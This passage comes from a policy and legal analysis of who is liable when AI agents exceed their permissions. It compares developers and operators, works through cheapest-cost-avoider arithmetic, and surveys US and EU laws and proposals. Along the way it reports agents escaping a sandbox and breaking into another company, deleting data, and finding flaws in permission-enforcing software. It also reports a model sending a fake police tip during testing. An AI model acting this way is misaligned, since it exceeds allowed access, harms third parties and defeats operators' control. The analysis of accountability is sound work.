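Records even differ in whom they call the deployer. In the AI Incident Database, one of the three sources, *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* lists AISI as the deployer in its own test, while *Muse Spark 1.1* lists Meta as both developer and deployer. Allmendinger and colleagues note that, in another case, the database listed both Meta and the hackers who exploited its AI system as deployers. The researchers didn't adopt that label for the hackers.

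### Why some failures never become public

Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched. The rest came to light in other ways, but that is much less likely when an agent deletes a company's own files and nobody outside notices.

The AI laboratories' incidents are unusually well documented because those companies keep transcripts and eventually searched them. But a letter from the Office of Representative Casar points out that the earliest of the incidents Anthropic first disclosed had gone undetected for about three months. The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach before its July announcement hadn't noticed anything either. A retailer with no transcripts and no security staff would probably learn less about its own incidents.

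*An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company*, an article from the American think tank AEI, argues that the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois would not have required the Hugging Face attack to be reported. If so, much of what is known about the most serious incident of 2026 depends on OpenAI's willingness to publish it.

Public records are also biased towards cases where permissions failed. When a narrow credential stops an agent from deleting something, nobody files an incident report, so the record mostly contains agents whose access was broad enough to do harm. Cases where a model notices a stray password and leaves it alone also go unreported. Incident counts therefore can't show which kind of protection prevents more harm. OWASP had the same problem when it compared prompt injection's low incident count with practitioners' fears.

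### What the cases support

| Case | Excessive access | Who set it | Would narrower access have prevented the harm? | Was the model's behaviour necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Changes to live data during development | Platform provider | Yes | Yes |
| Binance | Whatever the hijacked tool could reach | Operator, most likely | Perhaps not | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Package service shared by many agents | Developer as operator | Probably only by removing the service | Yes |
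| Anthropic and Meta | Open internet, by mistake | Developer and its testing partner | Yes | Yes |
| AISI | Open internet, on purpose | Operator | Mostly | Yes |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Unrestricted command line | Researchers as operators | Untested, but likely in some cases | Yes |

Supporters of regulating operators can point to the tests by Anthropic, Meta and AISI, in which whoever controlled the agents' environment could have blocked access the agents didn't need. AISI could have limited its agents to downloads, and a check before each test would have revealed that Irregular's environments were open. Neither step required advances in AI research. But these operators had far more expertise than most businesses. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, asked Osmonbekov what chance other organisations have of containing agents if the frontier developers can't.

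The strongest evidence for regulating model developers comes from AISI's comparison of models with the same access, and from what happened after OpenAI tightened its controls. A permission limit is only as reliable as the software that enforces it, and OpenAI's models found new flaws in that software within days. As models get better at finding such flaws, operators will depend more on developers to train models that don't look for them.

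Several cases also involved a company that was neither the model developer nor the agent's main user. Replit designed the database access, Irregular left internet access open, and JFrog's software had the flaws. Making only one party responsible would have left out at least one company that could have prevented harm, which favours dividing the duty.

The OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents are little help in deciding whether developers or operators should answer when they are different companies. Each company was both, so a duty on either role would have applied to all three. The incidents are a reason to cover a developer's internal use of its own agents. The Replit and AISI cases are more informative because the roles were separate, and neither incident would have happened without both the agent's access and the model's behaviour. Neither organisation trains frontier models, so the state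 frontier laws would not have required either of them to limit what its agents could do.

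## Who is liable when an agent exceeds its permissions

Even where no regulator has required limits on what an agent can do, someone who loses money or data because of it can sue, and a court then decides who pays. The prospect of paying for a deleted database gives an operator a reason to narrow the agent's credential and a model developer a reason to train the model better.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

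Economists who study liability usually recommend placing a loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost, whom lawyers call the cheapest cost avoider. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The aim is to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions, not to punish anyone.

For a hypothetical example of how the test applies to permissions, suppose many businesses run the same kind of agent, and each deployment has a 2% chance of destroying records worth $200,000. The expected loss is $4,000 per deployment. An operator can narrow the agent's credentials for $500, which cuts the chance to 0.2%. The model developer can spend $500 per deployment on better training, which halves whatever chance remains.

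| Precaution | Chance of loss | Expected loss | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Better training only | 1% | $2,000 | $500 | $2,500 |
| Narrow credentials only | 0.2% | $400 | $500 | $900 |
| Both | 0.1% | $200 | $1,000 | $1,200 |

Narrowing the agent's credentials, without better training, gives the lowest total. Once an operator has narrowed them, better training costs $500 but prevents only another $200 of expected loss. If every operator does this, the training isn't worth paying for.

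But some operators won't. When an agent keeps its broad credentials, better training prevents $2,000 of expected loss. The developer can't train the model only for careless customers, so it has to compare the cost with the average benefit. If q is the share of operators that don't narrow credentials, the average benefit per deployment is:

$200 × (1 − q) + $2,000 × q = $200 + $1,800q

The training prevents an average of more than $500 of expected loss per operator when q, the share of operators who keep broad credentials, is above one-sixth. With 600 operators, for example, the training costs $300,000. If 100 of them keep broad credentials, it prevents $200,000 of expected loss among those 100 and $100,000 among the other 500, so it breaks even. If 101 of the 600 keep them, the training is worth the cost.

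Whether the developer should pay for training therefore depends on what operators do, not on what they ought to do. Nobody seems to have measured how often operators restrict their agents' permissions. The closest available figure is Anthropic's estimate that 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, but it counted human approval as well as restricted permissions.

The one-in-six threshold also depends on the invented costs. Training is mostly a fixed cost, so the cost per deployment falls as a model becomes more popular. Training that costs $50 million comes to $500 per deployment over 100,000 deployments and $50 over a million. At $50, it would be worth paying for even if every operator narrowed its credentials. This is a good argument for giving developers of widely used models some of the liability.

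Narrowing credentials can also cost far more than $500. If an operator would lose $5,000 in value by removing an agent's permission to send mail, it should keep the permission, which adds only $3,600 in expected loss. Better training is then a cheaper precaution than narrowing credentials.

Making one party pay for everything tends to discourage the other's precautions. If only the developer paid, an operator would have no financial reason to spend $500 on narrow credentials, and the total cost could rise from $900 to $2,500. The developer usually can't see operators' credentials, so it would struggle to charge careless operators more. If only operators paid, the developer would gain from making a safer model only if customers chose it for its safety, and customers have trouble comparing models on safety.

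Negligence law can hold both the operator and the developer responsible. American judges often express the test with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which a party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. An operator that keeps unnecessarily broad credentials fails this test, because narrowing them would cost $500 and the expected loss is $3,600. A developer that skips the training fails it only if enough of its customers are careless. Under strict liability, by contrast, a party pays for the harm no matter how careful it was.

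### What the law already provides

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot was against Air Canada. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It wrongly told Moffatt to book at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days, although another page on the site said the airline didn't allow this. Air Canada refused the refund. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

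Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The decision supports holding the deploying organisation liable to its customers, but it does not bind other courts. The chatbot also gave wrong information rather than exceeding a permission, and nobody asked the tribunal whether a supplier should share the loss.

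A consumer's own agent raises a different problem. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The hotel has done nothing wrong and will want to be paid. Whether the user can recover the difference from the agent's provider may depend on the provider's own terms.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, rules out the excuse Air Canada used. A defendant that developed, modified or used AI cannot defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute covers developers as well as deploying firms, and it doesn't make anyone liable by itself. Mills (2026) therefore overstates the law in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* by describing it as assigning liability to the deploying firm. The claimant still has to prove negligence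 or another ground for the claim, and the defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or shares the fault with someone else. Developers and operators can therefore still blame each other, citing the operator's broad credential or the model's training.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving carelessness. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products that companies place on the market from December 9, 2026. For an agent, the manufacturer will usually be the application builder, but the model developer may also be liable as the maker of a defective component. If both are liable, the injured person can claim the whole amount from either.

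A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A claimant could argue that an agent sold with an unnecessary power to delete records fails this test. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively hard to prove. Both rules help claimants who have no access to a developer's training records or an operator's logs.

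Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A patient injured because the hospital's booking agent altered a record might have a claim against the agent's maker, but an employer whose office agent deleted the payroll records would not.

A business that merely uses an agent is not normally a manufacturer, so a claim about the agent's broad credential would fall under national negligence law. The business can become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the agent outside the original maker's control. As with the AI Act, much would depend on whether the original maker had anticipated the new permission. If the agent was already defective, the operator's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. The European Commission proposed another directive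 to make negligence claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### When nobody is liable

Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, has warned that an AI agent may do something that would be a crime if a person did it, while the victim has nobody to hold legally responsible. Stanciuc (2026) reports his remark from a Bloomberg article in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

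Hacking is the clearest example. A person who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would be committing a crime, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, generally requires proof of intent. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be prepared to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that reports of that incident would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

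Lawyers disagree about how far repeated incidents change this. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not seek a charge under the current statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argued that only the first company could claim not to have known what its agents might do. Kajunju has a point about later incidents, but knowing that a model sometimes hacks is different from knowing that it will break into a particular system, and looks more like recklessness than intent.

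A court can't put an agent on trial. In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose browser includes an agent that can shop for its users. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site, but Perplexity let its users continue and did not identify the agent to Amazon. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that the court rejected an order blocking Perplexity's tools and held that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the hacking law. Deciding which person is harder, because the user had given the agent permission to shop but the site's owner had refused it.

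Civil claims can fail for related reasons. An employer is usually liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, but an AI agent is not an employee and cannot commit a legal wrong. A negligence claim fails if no one was careless. Under product liability law, American courts disagree on whether software counts as a product and often refuse to compensate purely financial losses.

Suppose an operator gives an agent a narrow credential, and the model developer has tested the model thoroughly. The agent finds an unknown flaw and copies a rival company's files. A person who did this would probably face prosecution. Here, the rival could bear the loss because neither the operator nor the developer intended the break-in or was careless. AB 316 would not help the rival, whose claim would fail for lack of fault rather than because the agent acted autonomously.

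The gap may be narrower than Weil's remark suggests. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Ohm told the senators that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices could support civil claims, because common law can adapt to new situations. But he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Rossini likewise finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers.

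### Who pays in the end

Companies often agree to an indemnity clause, in which one promises to cover losses that another has to pay, so the company a court orders to compensate the victim may not be the one that finally pays. If a patient sues the hospital over an altered record, the hospital might recover the money from the software company that built its booking agent. Or the software company's terms could require the hospital to cover any claim the patient brings against the software company. Such clauses don't normally prevent the patient from suing.

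An indemnity can make prevention more likely. If an operator must pay for harm that results from choosing a broad credential against the developer's advice, it has a reason to spend $500 on a narrower one. But a clause that covers every loss also makes the operator pay for harm from poor training, which gives the developer less reason to improve the model.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that frontier developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the underlying model. A small business would usually have to accept such terms or find another supplier.

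### What the proposed laws would change

Several American proposals would change who pays when an agent causes harm. The relevant questions for permissions are whether granting a broad credential makes an operator liable, and whether the operator can then pass the cost to someone else by contract.

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would let people sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. A developer would also be strictly liable for a defective product that is unreasonably dangerous, even when someone misuses it in a foreseeable way. The bill would cover more losses than the EU directive does because it includes financial harm.

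The bill defines "developer" broadly to include anyone who designs or codes an AI system, so an application builder that gives an agent a needlessly broad credential could be liable for careless design. For a design claim, the injured person would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. A read-only connector or a setting that blocks deletions by default might qualify.

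The bill is much more lenient towards deployers, meaning organisations that only use the agent. A deployer becomes liable as a developer if it intentionally misuses the product or substantially modifies it. A modification is substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it, and it changes the product's purpose, function, design or manner of use. A business that carelessly gives a general office agent the right to delete files would probably avoid this liability, because the developer expects customers to connect their files and carelessness is not intentional misuse. The injured person might still have a negligence claim under state law.

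This is nearly the opposite of the result under the cheapest-avoider test when the operator could have narrowed the credential for $500. It also gives the developer an incentive to prohibit dangerous permissions in its instructions, since an operator that deliberately ignored those instructions would be easier to blame.

A deployer could still have to pay for a developer's mistakes. If the developer is insolvent, beyond the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the deployer is liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. The deployer can claim the money back from the developer, but this won't help much if the developer is bankrupt. A deployer such as a hospital would therefore have a reason to choose suppliers that could pay. If the developer is in court and solvent, the deployer can have itself dismissed from the case unless it modified or misused the agent.

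The bill would stop a developer from using its contract with a deployer to waive rights or "unreasonably" limit liability. It does not mention clauses that require a deployer to indemnify the developer. A deployer could argue that such a clause limits the developer's liability in practice, and a developer could reply that it only determines who pays afterwards. The bill would not prevent a developer from agreeing to cover a deployer's losses.

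**The AI Agent Accountability Act.** Hawley announced a second bill with Senator Chris Murphy on October 1, 2026, according to his press release, republished by Targeted News Service. It would amend the CFAA to make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a separate test for each. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could act against both.

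The developer's test closes part of the gap Weil describes, because prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone intended a particular break-in. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would be a strong case, since the company was measuring its models' ability to hack. The operator's test is harder to interpret because recklessness normally describes a person's state of mind. Courts would have to decide what it means for an agent to cause damage "recklessly".

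Granting a broad credential would not be enough to make an operator liable under this test. It might help show that the operator knew the danger, but the agent would also have to hack something. An agent that deletes records using a credential its operator deliberately gave it has probably not hacked anything, even if the deletion was a serious mistake. A contract could not transfer a criminal penalty to another company, but an indemnity might still cover civil damages unless the final text or a court prevents it.

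LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested widening the right to sue by letting consumers bring CFAA claims against both developers and deployers, with strict liability for serious injury or death.

Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7, 2026. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. This would help the rival company whose files an agent copied through an unknown flaw.

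Under such a rule, a developer could not escape liability by showing that it had trained the model well. It would probably argue that the operator's credential was the real cause. Neither report explains whether that argument would succeed under the draft, or whether a developer could make the operator reimburse it. The answers would greatly affect the operator's incentive to limit the credential's permissions.

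The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 model bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempts deployers, integrators and end users, so granting a broad credential would not make an operator liable under the bill. It would also void any contract that forces another company to indemnify a frontier developer.

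The institute reasons that the law makes people who blast or handle toxic chemicals pay for any harm because these activities remain dangerous even with good safeguards. Victims of frontier AI also can't easily prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a few laboratories. This reasoning is persuasive for a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, but less so when a careless administrator gives an agent control of a power station, because the exemption would remove an incentive for the person best placed to prevent the disaster. Victims could still sue that operator, though, because the bill preserves existing negligence claims.

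The bill would also make the developer of an open-weight model liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after release, including harm from modified versions. Developers could improve a model before release or buy insurance, but some would probably decide not to release it.

**Florida's practical-control proposal.** On September 8, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal and civil liability for companies that have practical control over an AI system's design, training, deployment or safety settings when the system takes part in a crime. Nair (2026), in *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes*, describes it as an early proposal, without a bill number, that Uthmeier's office was still developing with legislators.

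Practical control is a promising test of who is liable for an agent's permissions, although Uthmeier is mainly concerned with chatbots that help people commit crimes such as shootings. An operator that chooses an agent's credential controls part of the agent's deployment. A platform provider may control the agent's safety settings, and a model developer controls the model's training. An operator could therefore be liable for granting a broad credential, and the provider and developer could still be liable too. A contract could not easily change who had control when the harm happened, although it could give a supplier the sole right to change a setting in future.

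Lawmakers have also proposed broader rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act, a March discussion draft that would impose a duty of care on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. Under that duty, an operator that refused to spend $500 to prevent a foreseeable $3,600 loss would struggle to defend that decision. According to PYMNTS, a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would instead give developers some protection when licensed professionals use their products. Those professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, know the task well but usually can't test the model.

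| Proposal | Does granting a broad credential make the operator liable? | Can a contract shift the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Usually not if it only uses the agent; possibly if it built the agent | Developers can't unreasonably limit their liability; the effect on indemnities is unclear |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Only if the agent hacks and the operator knew the danger | Not for criminal penalties; perhaps for damages |
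| CLAIM Act | Unclear | Unclear |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | No, though existing negligence law still applies | Not from a frontier developer to another company |
| Florida's proposal | Possibly, through control of deployment | Probably not, since control is a matter of fact |

None of these proposals sets a standard for credentials. The duty of care in the Trump America AI Act draft comes closest to the cheapest-avoider test, because it would let a court look at what both the developer and the operator could have done.

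### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The Trump administration prefers liability to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to ensure that "creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc writes that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, also argues that existing liability laws work better than new rules.

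There is a reasonable economic case for relying on liability rather than limits set by a regulator. To set the right limit for every agent, a regulator would have to know what each one was for, how likely it was to fail and what its permissions were worth. The companies know more about all of this. An operator that expects to pay the full $200,000 for a destroyed database will narrow the credential without an official having to define "too broad". Liability also leaves harmless uses unrestricted, and courts can apply it to kinds of agents that legislators didn't anticipate.

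But Bessent's emphasis on creators might not place the loss on whoever could prevent it most cheaply. Current law also doesn't make clear whether the developer or the business using the agent should pay. If nobody is liable, as Weil warns could happen, nobody has to be careful to avoid a lawsuit.

Lawsuits also come late. Someone has to suffer harm, discover it and trace it to an agent before a court can consider the case. The victims that Anthropic reached before its July announcement had noticed nothing. The AI LEAD Act would give people four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, while the Future of Life Institute's bill would allow six years from discovery of the injury. By the time a court ruled, the operator might have replaced the model several times. Many victims would never sue over a loss as small as Moffatt's, particularly where no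 cheap tribunal is available.

Liability alone doesn't ensure prompt reporting, and it can discourage companies from disclosing incidents that might lead to claims. The administration has partly recognised this problem. In October, its Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate late reporting. This followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing.

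The other problem is that a defendant may be unable to pay. In the earlier example, suppose the operator is a small company with only $20,000. It cannot lose more than that, so a 2% chance of destroying $200,000 of someone else's records costs it an expected $400, not $4,000. Spending $500 to narrow the credential would reduce this to $40, a saving of only $360, so the company has no financial reason to do it. With these figures, liability creates that incentive only for operators with more than about $27,800 to lose.

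Small operators may therefore keep broad credentials even under a law that makes them fully liable. If they account for more than one in six deployments, better training is worth paying for, but developers have little reason to provide it unless they are also liable.

A large developer can also cause losses greater than it can pay for. The Future of Life Institute warns that a failure of frontier AI could cause more harm than any victim, deployer or insurer could absorb. A developer with $50 billion to lose has no more financial reason to prevent a $500 billion catastrophe than an equally likely $50 billion one. Compulsory insurance could help with smaller losses, because an insurer could ask to see an agent's permissions before setting a price, but it would not solve the problem of losses too large to insure.

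The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better when companies know more about a risk than regulators do, and that safety rules work better when companies might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Both conditions apply to agents' permissions. An operator usually knows best which records its agent needs, so a regulator's detailed list of approved credentials would soon be out of date. But a regulator could require basic precautions in advance, such as withholding deletion rights from agents that only need to read. Even companies that couldn't pay for a lost database would then have to take precautions before any data was lost.
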